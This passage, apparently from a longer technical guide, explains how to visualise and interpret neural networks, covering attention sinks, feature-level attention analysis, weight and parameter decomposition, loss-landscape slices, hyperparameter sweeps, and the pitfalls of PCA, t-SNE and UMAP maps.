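Su and colleagues give a formal test that labels a token a sink if its column total exceeds the average column total by some large factor, and they mention 1,000. Every row adds up to 1, so the average column total is always 1, and no column total can exceed the number of tokens. With a factor of 1,000, no token can qualify as a sink in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. To mark sinks in short texts, the maker of a visualisation needs a much lower threshold, or can look for large weights on short vectors.

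Some tools let users hide the attention sink. AttentionViz then rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, which can make an almost inactive head look active. If the first token has a weight of 0.95 and two others have 0.03 and 0.02, hiding the first changes the others to 0.6 and 0.4. It is better to leave the small weights as they are and print "95 per cent on the first token" beside the picture. Colouring tokens by their largest weight has a similar weakness, since every token in this head would get a strong colour unless the program left out the sink.

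Newer designs may make some of these precautions unnecessary. Su and colleagues describe gated attention, in which the network also learns to compute from the input how much of the attention result to let through. This reduces sinks, but where a gate scales a head's output, a picture of contributions has to include the gate.

### Why a head attends where it does

The weights show where a head attends but not why. BertViz can break a single score down into the products of matching entries in the query and the key, but those entries rarely have a clear meaning. Researchers now use the features of sparse autoencoders instead. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, replace each token's activations with a sum of features and multiply out the score:

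score = Σₐ Σ_b (amount of feature *a* at *i*) × (amount of feature *b* at *j*) × (fit between *a* and *b* in this head) + remainder

The display lists feature pairs, with the largest terms first. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An attribution graph that holds attention fixed could show only that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier one. The feature pairs suggested that some heads attend to names in general and to the name of an aunt or uncle in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from what those heads used to find "Sally", the model predicted common aunts' names instead.

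A list of feature pairs explains one attention score, but the attention weight depends on every score in the row. If one token scores 3 and the only other token scores 5, the first gets a weight of just 0.12. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way of finding which other tokens mattered. The list can also be long, since 50 active features at each token make 2,500 pairs. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) tries to replace such lists with simple rules, but its analysis assumes one feature per token, which fails when a score depends on a balance of several pairs. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains attention to be sparse, which leaves fewer heads and links to explain.

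Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start instead from a concept the researcher chooses. They compare query-key pairs that match on the concept with pairs that differ on it, keeping everything else the same, and use the difference to find the directions that carry the concept. In a small network with two known concepts, swapping those directions between two tokens moved all the attention from one to the other. The method can find only concepts that the researcher thought to test.

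Luger and colleagues show how misleading the visible words can be. In one text about a trip to Zambia, a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". This head often links a place to something that doesn't belong with it, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Lines drawn between words could not have revealed this, because the attention depended on the information stored at "a" and not on the word itself.

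A few clear examples also don't establish what a head does in general. Another head in the same model linked the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Luger and colleagues tested each year from 1000 to 1999 and found strong attention only up to 1986, although examples had suggested a rule for the whole range. The head also joined the pieces of long words and linked line breaks, so a picture based only on dates would have left out most of what it does.

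### Does attention explain a prediction?

Two papers in 2019 disagreed about whether attention weights explain a network's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, with an attention layer near the output. They found that a word's attention weight often correlated only weakly with its gradient and with the change in the output when they left the word out. They then shuffled the weights, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would leave the prediction almost unchanged, which they often found. They argued that if a network would give the same answer while attending to quite different words, its attention weights can't be the reason for the answer.

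Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network learns its attention together with its other parameters, so substituting different attention weights for one text doesn't produce an alternative network. They first gave all words equal weight, and accuracy hardly fell on some of the datasets. Attention contributed little there, so those datasets couldn't settle the question. They also retrained networks from different random starting values to see how much the attention weights vary by chance.

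In the most informative experiment in "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained complete networks to make nearly the same predictions as the originals with different attention, which worked to some extent. They then gave both sets of attention weights to a much simpler network that processes each word separately. The original weights helped it more than the imitators' did, so the original attention had captured something about which words matter for the task.

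The two results are compatible. Jain and Wallace showed that a prediction may not depend on one particular pattern of attention, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the learned pattern is not arbitrary. Neither result applies directly to GPT-2, which has 12 successive layers of attention, so a token in the later layers already contains information from many others. *Dodrio* (2021) cites later evidence that attention gives insight into what models have learned, which is a weaker claim than that it explains a particular answer. The BertViz documentation recommends saliency methods rather than attention for finding out how the input affected a prediction.

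An attention picture can reliably show where a head took information from in a given text, because it shows the weights the network used. With the lengths of the vectors added, it can also show how much the head took from each token. Pictures for a random sample of texts can show how often the head behaves this way. An experiment is needed to find out whether the attention mattered for the answer. In Vig's example, the line from "She" to "nurse" suggests a gender bias. A researcher could test this by setting that weight to zero and checking whether GPT-2 still continues the text as if the nurse were speaking. But an unchanged answer wouldn't prove that the head was irrelevant. Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads to get their effects, and suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, later heads make up for it. When they held the other heads'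 attention fixed, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

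## Showing weights and parameter spaces

A network's learned weights are the same for every text, unlike its attention weights. People call the learned weights parameters, but also use the word for settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. A third kind of picture, the loss landscape, shows what the loss would be with other weights. The loss measures how wrong the network's predictions are, and training is meant to reduce it.

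*Towards a pattern language for visualizing AI* lists weights separately from "parameter spaces", which Johnson says show how parameters change together. Loss landscapes and comparisons of settings fit this description, but a picture of the learned weights does not, because training has already fixed their values.

### Labelling the rows and columns

Each block of GPT-2 small has a 768 by 3,072 matrix of weights leading into its MLP neurons. A heatmap of this matrix would have about 2.4 million cells, and its neurons would be in an arbitrary order, as in a heatmap of activations. For networks with one hidden layer, *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) gives the formal reason: renumbering the hidden neurons doesn't change the output, as long as each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights.

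*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares reading bare weights to reading a compiled program with unnamed variables. Its examples come from the image classifier InceptionV1. The weights between two of the classifier's layers form a four-dimensional array: two dimensions for relative position in the image, one for the input channel and one for the output channel. Choosing one input channel and one output channel leaves a grid small enough to fit easily on a page.

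Suppose such a grid has weights of 0.5 in its top row, 0 in the middle row and −0.5 in the bottom row. By itself, the grid shows only that the second unit responds more when the first is active above it, and less when the first is active below. If the first unit detects windows and the second detects cars, the grid means that windows count as evidence for a car when they are high up and against it when they are low down. Voss and colleagues found a similar arrangement in a real car detector, which broadly responds to windows above wheels. They label units using optimised images, so any doubts about those images also apply to the labels. The first layer's inputs don't need labels of this kind, because they are the red, green and blue values of pixels.

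Small multiples extend this to more connections. A figure for one output unit can show a grid for each of the inputs with the largest weights. A figure for two related families of units can put one family in the rows and the other in the columns, as Voss and colleagues do with curve detectors. As with coloured text, all the grids need the same colour scale, with white for zero.

Weights can show a pattern even when they are unlabelled. Voss and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce a neuron's many input channels to three groups, which they coloured red, green and blue. In the last few layers of some networks, almost every neuron's weights formed horizontal bands. The picture makes the bands quick to spot, but it doesn't show what they do.

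A picture of only the largest weights can leave out most of a neuron's input. Suppose ten inputs have weights of 0.3 and another 500 have weights of 0.01. If every input has an activation of 1, the ten contribute 3 in total and the 500 contribute 5. Voss and colleagues don't know how much of a real network's behaviour depends on small weights. Factorising the weights keeps more of them, but the resulting groups can mix several meanings, and each neuron may need its own set of groups.

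One unit may also affect another only through a layer between them. Voss and colleagues multiply the weights along each path and add the results to get what they call expanded weights. The expanded weights of one unit that detects black and white in the centre of its view showed that it responds to an absence of colour there. But the addition can hide a strong influence. Suppose a unit excites one intermediate detector with a weight of 0.5 and inhibits another with −0.5, and both excite the output with a weight of 1. The expanded weight is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, even though the unit affects the output whenever only one of the detectors is active. This cancellation happens with InceptionV1's boundary detectors, so a blank grid of expanded weights doesn't prove that two units are unconnected.

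### Splitting a language model's weights into simpler parts

Language models have no image grids, and a single neuron or attention head often does several jobs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore split the weights themselves into simpler parts. They worked on a small transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, and rewrote each of 24 weight matrices as

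*W* = Σ_c *u*_c *v*_cᵀ + Δ

Each term *u*_c *v*_cᵀ is a subcomponent. It measures how far the incoming activations point along the direction *v*_c and adds that amount of the direction *u*_c to the output. Δ is whatever the subcomponents don't cover, and training keeps it small.

A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then removes the subcomponents rated unnecessary, fully or partly, and penalises any change in the model's output. It tries both random combinations of removals and combinations that an adversarial search picks to change the output as much as possible.

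Combinations are worth trying because two parts can cancel each other out. If one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing either one changes the score by 5, but removing both changes nothing. A test that removes all the supposedly unnecessary parts at once would wrongly count both as unnecessary.

The result had 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use and an average of 205 were necessary at each token. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available over an eightfold range, the number in use hardly changed. With transcoders, which are networks that imitate an MLP using sparse features, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available. Subcomponents have an advantage for visualisation because the number of things to draw depends less on a setting the researcher chose.

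One display marks text with a green background where a subcomponent is necessary and a coloured underline that shows how strongly it responds. One subcomponent responds to most uses of verbs such as "is" and "seems", but is necessary mainly after "it", "there" or "here". A display with a single colour could show only the response or the necessity.

Other pictures show how the subcomponents are spread over attention heads. A heatmap of their sizes in each head shows that most query and key subcomponents have some weight in every head of the layer. A set of line charts, one per head, plots how strongly query-key pairs interact at different distances between tokens, with the ten strongest pairs in colour and the rest in grey. One pair interacts more strongly at short distances in several heads. When the researchers removed its query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all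 the heads that had attended to them. A picture of any one of those heads would have shown only part of the mechanism.

Bushnaq and colleagues also draw graphs of how subcomponents influence one another on a single prompt. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. One graph traces this prediction through only six subcomponents in two paths. One path carries the femaleness of "princess" forward, and the other responds to the verb "lost". Running the model with only those six raises the probability to 0.895, but it falls below 0.0005 when the adversarial search chooses which of the other subcomponents to switch partly back on. The six are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out the parts that suppress competing answers. A graph built to withstand such adversarial choices needed 150 subcomponents and kept the probability at 0.443.

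Bushnaq and colleagues list several things that their method leaves unexplained:

- The graphs show how much one part influenced another, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone.
- The researchers traced only a few paths through the 150-part graph and did not try to understand the rest.
- Longer adversarial searches still found combinations of "unnecessary" parts that wrecked the output. It is unclear how much resistance to ask for, since a strict enough test would also reject descriptions that seem valid.
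- The method has yet to work on a larger model.

The subcomponents also don't capture all of the model's ability. With only the necessary ones switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original model did after roughly a tenth of its training computation.

A manual edit gives some evidence that the parts are real. Bushnaq and colleagues took a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons and changed its output direction to favour the letter "o", so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects elsewhere. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did better, and they say they picked a favourable case.

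### Slicing a loss landscape

A loss landscape has one dimension for every weight, so people draw a slice through it. They start from the trained weights *θ*\*, choose two directions *δ* and *η*, each with one number per weight, and plot

*f*(*α*, *β*) = *L*(*θ*\* + *αδ* + *βη*)

where *L* is the loss and *α* and *β* are the distances moved along the two directions. The centre of the plot is the trained network, and every other point is a network with altered weights. A grid of 51 by 51 points requires 2,601 measurements of the loss, each over the whole dataset. People usually draw the result as contours or as a surface with hills and valleys.

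The directions are often random, which makes the scale of the weights a problem. Many networks use ReLU units, which set negative values to zero and leave positive ones alone. Take a tiny network with two weights, both equal to 1, that should give an output of 1 for an input of 1. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input. But a step of 0.1 is now 1 per cent of the first weight and 100 per cent of the second:

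| Network | First weight | Second weight | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Original after a step of 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 0.044 |
| Rescaled | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rescaled after a step of 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.2 | 2.02 | 1.040 |

The same step causes about 24 times as much error in the rescaled network. Its plot would show a much steeper valley, though the two networks compute the same function.

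Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, remove this effect with filter normalisation. A filter is the set of weights leading into one unit. They rescale each part of the random direction to match the length of the filter that it will change:

*d*ᵢⱼ ← (*d*ᵢⱼ / ‖*d*ᵢⱼ‖) ‖*θ*ᵢⱼ‖

Here *θ*ᵢⱼ is filter *j* of layer *i*, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the matching part of the direction. A step of 0.1 now changes every filter by 10 per cent of its length. In the example, the original weights become 1.1 and 1.1, the rescaled weights become 11 and 0.11, and both networks give 1.21.

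Li, Xu and colleagues showed that the problem also arises in practice. They trained an image classifier using batches of 128 or 8,192 images per training step, and plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution lay in a wider valley than the large-batch one. When they trained with weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, the large-batch solution had the wider valley, although small batches still gave lower test error. The widths in the plots had mostly reflected the size of the weights. With filter normalisation, the differences in width were much smaller, and the flatter solutions had lower test error.

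*Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports that some networks' plots still have exploding values after filter normalisation, because limiting the change in the weights doesn't limit the change in a layer's outputs. *Hide & Seek* (Da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) argues that existing measures of sharpness (how steeply the loss rises around a solution) fail for transformers, because attention allows many more weight changes that don't affect the network's function. For example, doubling every query and halving every key leaves the attention scores unchanged.

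### What a slice leaves out

A surface can curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others, like a saddle. Its curvature along a random direction *δ* is Σᵢ *κ*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ², where the *κ*ᵢ are the curvatures along the surface's main directions, so a random slice blends all of them. Li, Xu and colleagues point out that if a slice curves downwards, the full surface must do so somewhere, but the full surface may not be a bowl even if the slice is shaped like one.

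*Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (Böttcher and Wheeler, 2022) shows how easily a random slice can hide a saddle. One of its test surfaces has a curvature of 1 in 1,000 directions and −1 in 800. (The 800 comes from the paper's formula; its text has 900.) If the entries of *δ* come from a standard normal distribution, the curvature along it averages 1,000 − 800 = 200, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 1,800) = 60, so a random line will almost always curve upwards. Of 10,000 random slices, only about 0.5 per cent showed the saddle.

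Böttcher and Wheeler found the same in real networks. ResNet-56, an image classifier with 855,770 parameters, seemed to sit at the bottom of a bowl in a random slice with filter normalisation. A slice along the directions of strongest upward and downward curvature showed a saddle, with curvatures of 5,007.9 and −16.4. The downward curvature is only 0.3 per cent as strong as the upward, so it hardly changes the picture here. It mattered more in DenseNet-121, where moving a short way along the downward direction cut the training loss to less than a tenth of its value at the supposed minimum. The loss on test images was large there, so the network was no better as a classifier.

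Random slices can also miss a dangerous direction. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, tested language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Along random directions, scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety stayed the same up to a certain distance and then collapsed, so the plot has a flat floor and steep walls. Along the worst direction they could find, the scores collapsed almost at once. For one model and one safety test, they could say with 99 per cent confidence that over 90 per cent of directions were safe up to a stated distance. By the formula used earlier for photographs of hands, testing 44 random directions and finding no exception would support such a claim, but no practical number of random directions would be likely to include the worst one.

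The flat floor also depends on the measure plotted on the vertical axis. Chen and colleagues plotted the share of wrong answers, which changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. When they used measures based on the model's probabilities, the surface was smooth. The caption of a loss landscape should therefore state that measure as well as the directions and the normalisation.

A slice through parameter space is more useful when it follows a change that somebody might make. Chen and colleagues drew slices towards fine-tuned weights. Safety collapsed quickly along the direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful examples, while the other abilities remained.

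For the same reason, random slices show the path of training poorly. The average overlap between two random directions in *n* dimensions, measured by the cosine of their angle, is about √(2/(π*n*)). For ResNet-56 this is 0.0009, so almost none of the path would appear in the plot. Li, Xu and colleagues chose the two directions in which the weights had varied most during training, which captured 40 to 90 per cent of the variation. The choice of plane can also change the apparent shape of the surface. In *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), the surface for a spacecraft controller looks like a shallow arch on a random plane, with no well-defined basin.

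### Does a flat valley mean a better network?

Recent evidence is against treating a wide valley as a sign of quality, as many readers have done since Li, Xu and colleagues found that flatter plots went with lower test error. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared several kinds of image classifier trained with and without common aids to generalisation, such as weight decay and altered copies of the training images. Each comparison used ten pairs of networks, with the same starting weights and order of data within each pair. The aids often led to sharper solutions that did better on new images.

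A simpler experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues suggests why. They trained networks to separate two rings of points, then moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but the solutions became sharper as the gap narrowed. A sharp valley can therefore mean that the task requires a precise boundary. These results use numerical measures of sharpness that the rescaling described above doesn't change. They weaken the general rule, but they don't show that the plots of Li, Xu and colleagues were wrong for their own networks.

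In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that sharpness explains much more about generalization when combined with a measure of the network's complexity, but that the result depends heavily on how far they moved the weights. A plot's range matters for the same reason: a valley that looks flat within 0.1 of the centre may be steep at 1. Plots for comparison need the same range, and each should have its test error beside it as a number.

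### Comparing settings in a sweep

A sweep trains the network several times with different settings. It tells more than one run when the effect of one setting depends on another. Momentum is an example, and Johnson's catalogue lists an article about it under parameter spaces. With momentum, each training step repeats a share *m* of the previous one. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature *κ*, training settles only if

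learning rate < 2(1 + *m*) / *κ*

Without momentum, the limit on the learning rate is 2/*κ*, and with a momentum of 0.9 it is 3.8/*κ*. Someone who tries a learning rate of 3/*κ* without momentum will see training fail and may conclude that the rate is too high. A heatmap with learning rate on one axis and momentum on the other would show that the same rate works when momentum is higher.

Real sweeps are noisier. Li, Xu and colleagues report these test errors, in per cent, for ResNet-56 under two settings:

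| | Batch of 128 | Batch of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 8.26 | 13.93 |
| Weight decay of 0.0005 | 5.89 | 10.59 |

Comparing all four runs shows that weight decay and smaller batches both lower the error, and that smaller batches lower it more. The best run alone, with an error of 5.89, doesn't separate the two effects. Weight decay lowers the error by 2.37 points with small batches and by 3.34 with large ones, so it seems to matter more for large batches.

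That last conclusion is doubtful, because it rests on a gap of 0.97 points between two differences. If repeated runs with the same settings have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a comparison that combines four results has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √4 = 0.6, so 0.97 could easily be chance. Li, Xu and colleagues also ran the sweep with Adam, another training method, and weight decay then lowered the error by almost the same amount for both batch sizes (1.88 and 1.94 points). Two small tables side by side make this easy to see.

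A sweep can also vary something that isn't on its axes. If every run makes the same number of passes through the data, a batch size of 128 gives 32 times as many training steps as a batch size of 4,096. Readers then can't separate the effect of batch size from that of the extra steps, so the caption should state what the runs had in common.

Four results fit in a table of plain numbers. With perhaps 50 or 100 combinations of settings, a heatmap's colours help the reader find the region that works and see how wide it is. Learning rates should go up by equal factors, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and failed runs, like other outliers, need their own mark. A heatmap of final errors doesn't show whether a run was still improving when it stopped, but linking each cell to a line chart of that run does. The best of 100 results is probably partly due to luck, so the developer should repeat that run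 with new random starting weights before trusting its score.

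## Projecting many dimensions onto a map

A heatmap of learning rate against momentum is easy to read because both axes have a meaning. Wu recommends looking for meaningful axes first, and using automatic dimensionality reduction only when nobody can define any. Automatic methods often produce maps whose axes have no meaning.

### Axes that already mean something

Wu's first example comes from Google PAIR's *What Have Language Models Learned?*, an interactive article that Adam Pearce wrote about BERT in 2021. To fill in a missing word, BERT gives a probability to each of more than 30,000 words and word fragments. Pearce compares these probabilities for sentences that differ in one detail, such as the state where somebody buys something. BERT gives high probabilities to cattle and horses in some states, and to clothes, books and art in New York. A scatter plot can use the probabilities from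 two such sentences as its axes, so that the words furthest from the diagonal depend most on the state. Pearce also starts sentences with "In" and a year to see how BERT's predictions for men and women change over time. For this comparison, Wu recommends a line chart with the year on the horizontal axis and the top words written at the side.

The axes are clear, but the chart shows BERT's predictions rather than historical data. The predicted gap between men and women shrinks by about the same amount for every job between 1908 and 2018, whereas in reality accounting and some other occupations stopped being mostly male.

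Wu's other example is the data map, the chart that helps developers find wrong labels. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, call the mean on one axis confidence (*μ*) and the standard deviation on the other variability. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 for the correct label give a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0.4. Four probabilities of 0.1 give a confidence of 0.1 and a variability of 0. Swayamdipta and colleagues call examples with high variability ambiguous, and those with low confidence and low variability hard to learn. Most examples have high confidence and low variability, and they call these easy to learn.

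The axes were also useful for choosing training data. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande, a set of commonsense puzzles. It scored 87.6 per cent on a separately collected test, against 86.0 for a model trained on the full set, though it did slightly worse on WinoGrande's own validation set (78.7 against 79.7). Examples kept fairly stable positions across runs with different random starting values (the average correlation was at least 0.75), but an example can move to another region when the model changes.

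The points in a data map fill a curved shape because the standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 with mean *μ* can't exceed √(*μ*(1 − *μ*)). That limit is 0.5 for a mean confidence of 0.5 but only 0.3 for a mean confidence of 0.9, so the corners on the high-variability side must be empty, and readers shouldn't take the shape for a discovery.

### How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP draw a map

The 768 activations that GPT-2 passes from block to block have no such names, so people leave the choice of axes to an algorithm.

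**Principal component analysis** (PCA) centres the data at zero and finds the direction along which the points vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest variance at a right angle to the first, and plots each point by its position along the two. Each axis is a weighted sum of the original dimensions, so it has a definition, though not always a simple meaning.

PCA preserves only the part of a distance that lies in the plotted plane, although Wu's slides credit it with preserving global distances. The points (0, 0, 0) and (3, 4, 12) are 13 apart, but they look 5 apart if the map drops the third dimension. A distance on a PCA map is therefore a lower limit on the true one, so a wide gap is real, but points that look close may be far apart in a direction the map leaves out. The share of the variance along each axis shows how much is missing. If the two axes account for 30 per cent, the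 map has lost 70 per cent of the average squared distance between points.

**t-SNE** (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008, tries to keep neighbours together. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out its steps. It first calculates how strongly each point *xᵢ* counts every other point *xⱼ* as a neighbour:

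*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−‖*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*‖² / 2*σᵢ*²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖*xᵢ* − *x*ₖ‖² / 2*σᵢ*²)

For a point whose only neighbours are at distances of 1, 2 and 3, a *σᵢ* of 1 gives shares of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The user sets a number called the perplexity, roughly how many neighbours each point should have, and the program finds the *σᵢ* that produces it. It then averages the two directions and divides by the number of points *n*, which gives the affinity *P*ᵢⱼ = (*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)) / 2*n*. On the map, where the points have positions *yᵢ*, the affinity has another formula:

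*Q*ᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖*y*ₖ − *y*ₗ‖²)⁻¹

The program starts from some arrangement and moves the points to reduce

Σ_{i≠j} *P*ᵢⱼ log(*P*ᵢⱼ / *Q*ᵢⱼ)

Each pair counts in proportion to *P*ᵢⱼ, so separating two close neighbours adds a large penalty. Distant pairs have affinities near zero, so the exact distance between them hardly matters.

The same formulas make the size of a cluster on the map meaningless. If the three neighbours were at distances of 10, 20 and 30, the program would choose a *σᵢ* of 10 and get the same shares as before, so a tight cluster and one ten times as wide can come out the same size.

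**UMAP** is a newer method, which Leland McInnes, John Healy and James Melville introduced in *UMAP* (2018). It joins each point to its *k* nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight:

*v*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−(*d*ᵢⱼ − *ρᵢ*) / *σᵢ*)

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance and *ρᵢ* is the distance to the nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. The program combines the weights in the two directions as *v* = *v*(*j*|*i*) + *v*(*i*|*j*) − *v*(*j*|*i*) *v*(*i*|*j*). It then adjusts the layout so that map similarities, 1/(1 + *a*‖*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*‖²ᵇ) with constants *a* and *b*, match these weights as closely as possible. In practice it pulls linked points together and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart. The tutorial *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) discusses this shortcut, called negative sampling.

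According to *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023), UMAP assumes that the data are spread evenly over a curved surface. It therefore measures distances on a different scale in dense regions, so cluster sizes are meaningless, as they are in t-SNE. Ghojogh and colleagues describe a variant, densMAP, that is designed to preserve density.

The table shows what a reader may conclude from each map.

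| What the reader sees | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two points close together | They may be far apart in the full space | They are probably neighbours, but this needs checking | As for t-SNE |
| Separate clusters | The gap is real, though each cluster may be spread out in other directions | The data may be grouped, but possibly only very weakly | As for t-SNE |
| Distance between clusters | A lower limit on the true distance | No reliable meaning | Little reliable meaning, though UMAP aims to keep more of the overall layout |
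| Size of a cluster | Its spread along the two plotted directions | No meaning | No meaning |
| No isolated points | Outliers may lie in a direction left out | Outliers may sit at the edge of a cluster | Outliers may sit deep inside a cluster |
| Left, right, up and down | Positions on two weighted sums | No meaning | No meaning |

### The same map from strong and weak clusters

Mathematicians had already proved that t-SNE shows clusters when the data contain sufficiently well-separated ones. Readers need the reverse inference, whether clusters on the map reflect clusters in the data. Bergam and colleagues proved that readers can't infer from the map how strong the clusters in the data are.

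They measure strength by the silhouette score. For one point it is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster, and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score for a dataset is the average over its points. It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and 0 when the clusters are no further from each other than their own members are. The theorem applies to any dataset with a defined score and at least two points in each cluster. For any fraction *ε* above 0 and up to 1, another dataset exists whose score is *ε* times as high and whose t-SNE solutions are exactly the same at every perplexity.

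An example with two clusters of 100 points shows the cause. Points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 10 apart, so the score is (10 − 1)/10 = 0.9. Now we add 10,000 to every squared distance by giving each point a new dimension of its own and moving it about 70.7 along that dimension. Any two points then differ in two of the new dimensions, and each difference adds 70.7², or about 5,000.

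| | Original | After adding 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance within a cluster | 1 | √10,001 ≈ 100.005 |
| Distance between clusters | 10 | √10,100 ≈ 100.499 |
| Silhouette score | 0.9 | 0.005 |
| Variance along PCA's first axis | 98% | 1% |
| t-SNE's solutions | The same | The same |

In the formula for *p*(*j*|*i*), adding a constant *C* to the squared distances multiplies every exponential by exp(−*C*/2*σᵢ*²). This factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels and the affinities stay the same. t-SNE uses nothing else about the data. PCA would still separate the two clusters in this example, but its first axis would carry only 1 per cent of the variance, which is a clear warning to readers if the maker reports it.

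Real data can behave like this. If independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects each of 768 activations, it adds about 1,536 to every squared distance, with a typical variation of only 5 per cent. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring a constant of this kind may help t-SNE to filter out noise. In the example, every point's nearest 99 neighbours belong to its own cluster before and after the change, so the map correctly shows which points belong together. A t-SNE map of activations can therefore support the claim that two kinds of text differ, but not the claim that the network keeps them far apart.

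The problem is worse when all distances are nearly equal. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points at exactly equal distances and changed the squared distances by at most 1 per cent. Different changes led t-SNE to produce completely different maps. They proved that small changes to such data can produce any map that t-SNE can draw for that number of points. In experiments, they found similar instability in UMAP. Running PCA before t-SNE, a common practice, removes the exact invariance, but they still obtained similar maps from datasets with very different scores.

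### One added point, and many lost outliers

A single point can also ruin a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them as expected. They then added one point at the average of the data, and the separation disappeared. In so many dimensions, the average is typically only about 71 per cent as far from a point as the other points are, so it becomes nearly every point's nearest neighbour and takes affinity away from the real clusters. PCA was hardly affected. UMAP was less sensitive than t-SNE to one such point, but its map could change shape when there were several.

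Including an average activation in the data before running t-SNE could distort the rest of the map, so it is safer to run t-SNE first and then mark the centre of the points.

t-SNE hides outliers. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing its distance from the other points by the width of the group those points form, or by 1 if the width is less than 1. However extreme the outlier is in the data, this ratio can't exceed about 3.27 on a t-SNE map of a large dataset (the theorem gives 3.266, though the paper's text also gives 3.6). In practice it seldom exceeded 0.2. This is because a point's shares *p*(*j*|*i*) must add up to 1, so even the most remote point has neighbours, and t-SNE pulls it towards them.

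The UMAP formula has a similar effect. It subtracts the distance to a point's nearest neighbour from the distance to each of its neighbours, so a point with neighbours at distances of 101, 102 and 103 gets the same weights as one with neighbours at 1, 2 and 3. This probably explains why UMAP often placed outliers inside clusters in the same experiments.

Bergam and colleagues tested both effects on 2,225 BBC news articles about five topics, each represented by 1,024 numbers from a language model. Adding 220 points near the averages of large groups roughly halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE map. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not harm the clusters, but t-SNE can hide the outliers themselves. In a sample of financial data with 50 fraudulent users among 5,050, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. A developer looking for unusual activations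 should therefore rank the points by their distance to their nearest neighbours in the full space, rather than look for isolated points on a t-SNE or UMAP map.

### How people misuse these maps

In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) counted 21,249 papers outside computer science, mathematics and engineering that cite dimensionality reduction methods. They then closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. Of these, 65 per cent compared clusters, 48 per cent gave meaning to regions or directions of the map, and 7 per cent discussed outliers.

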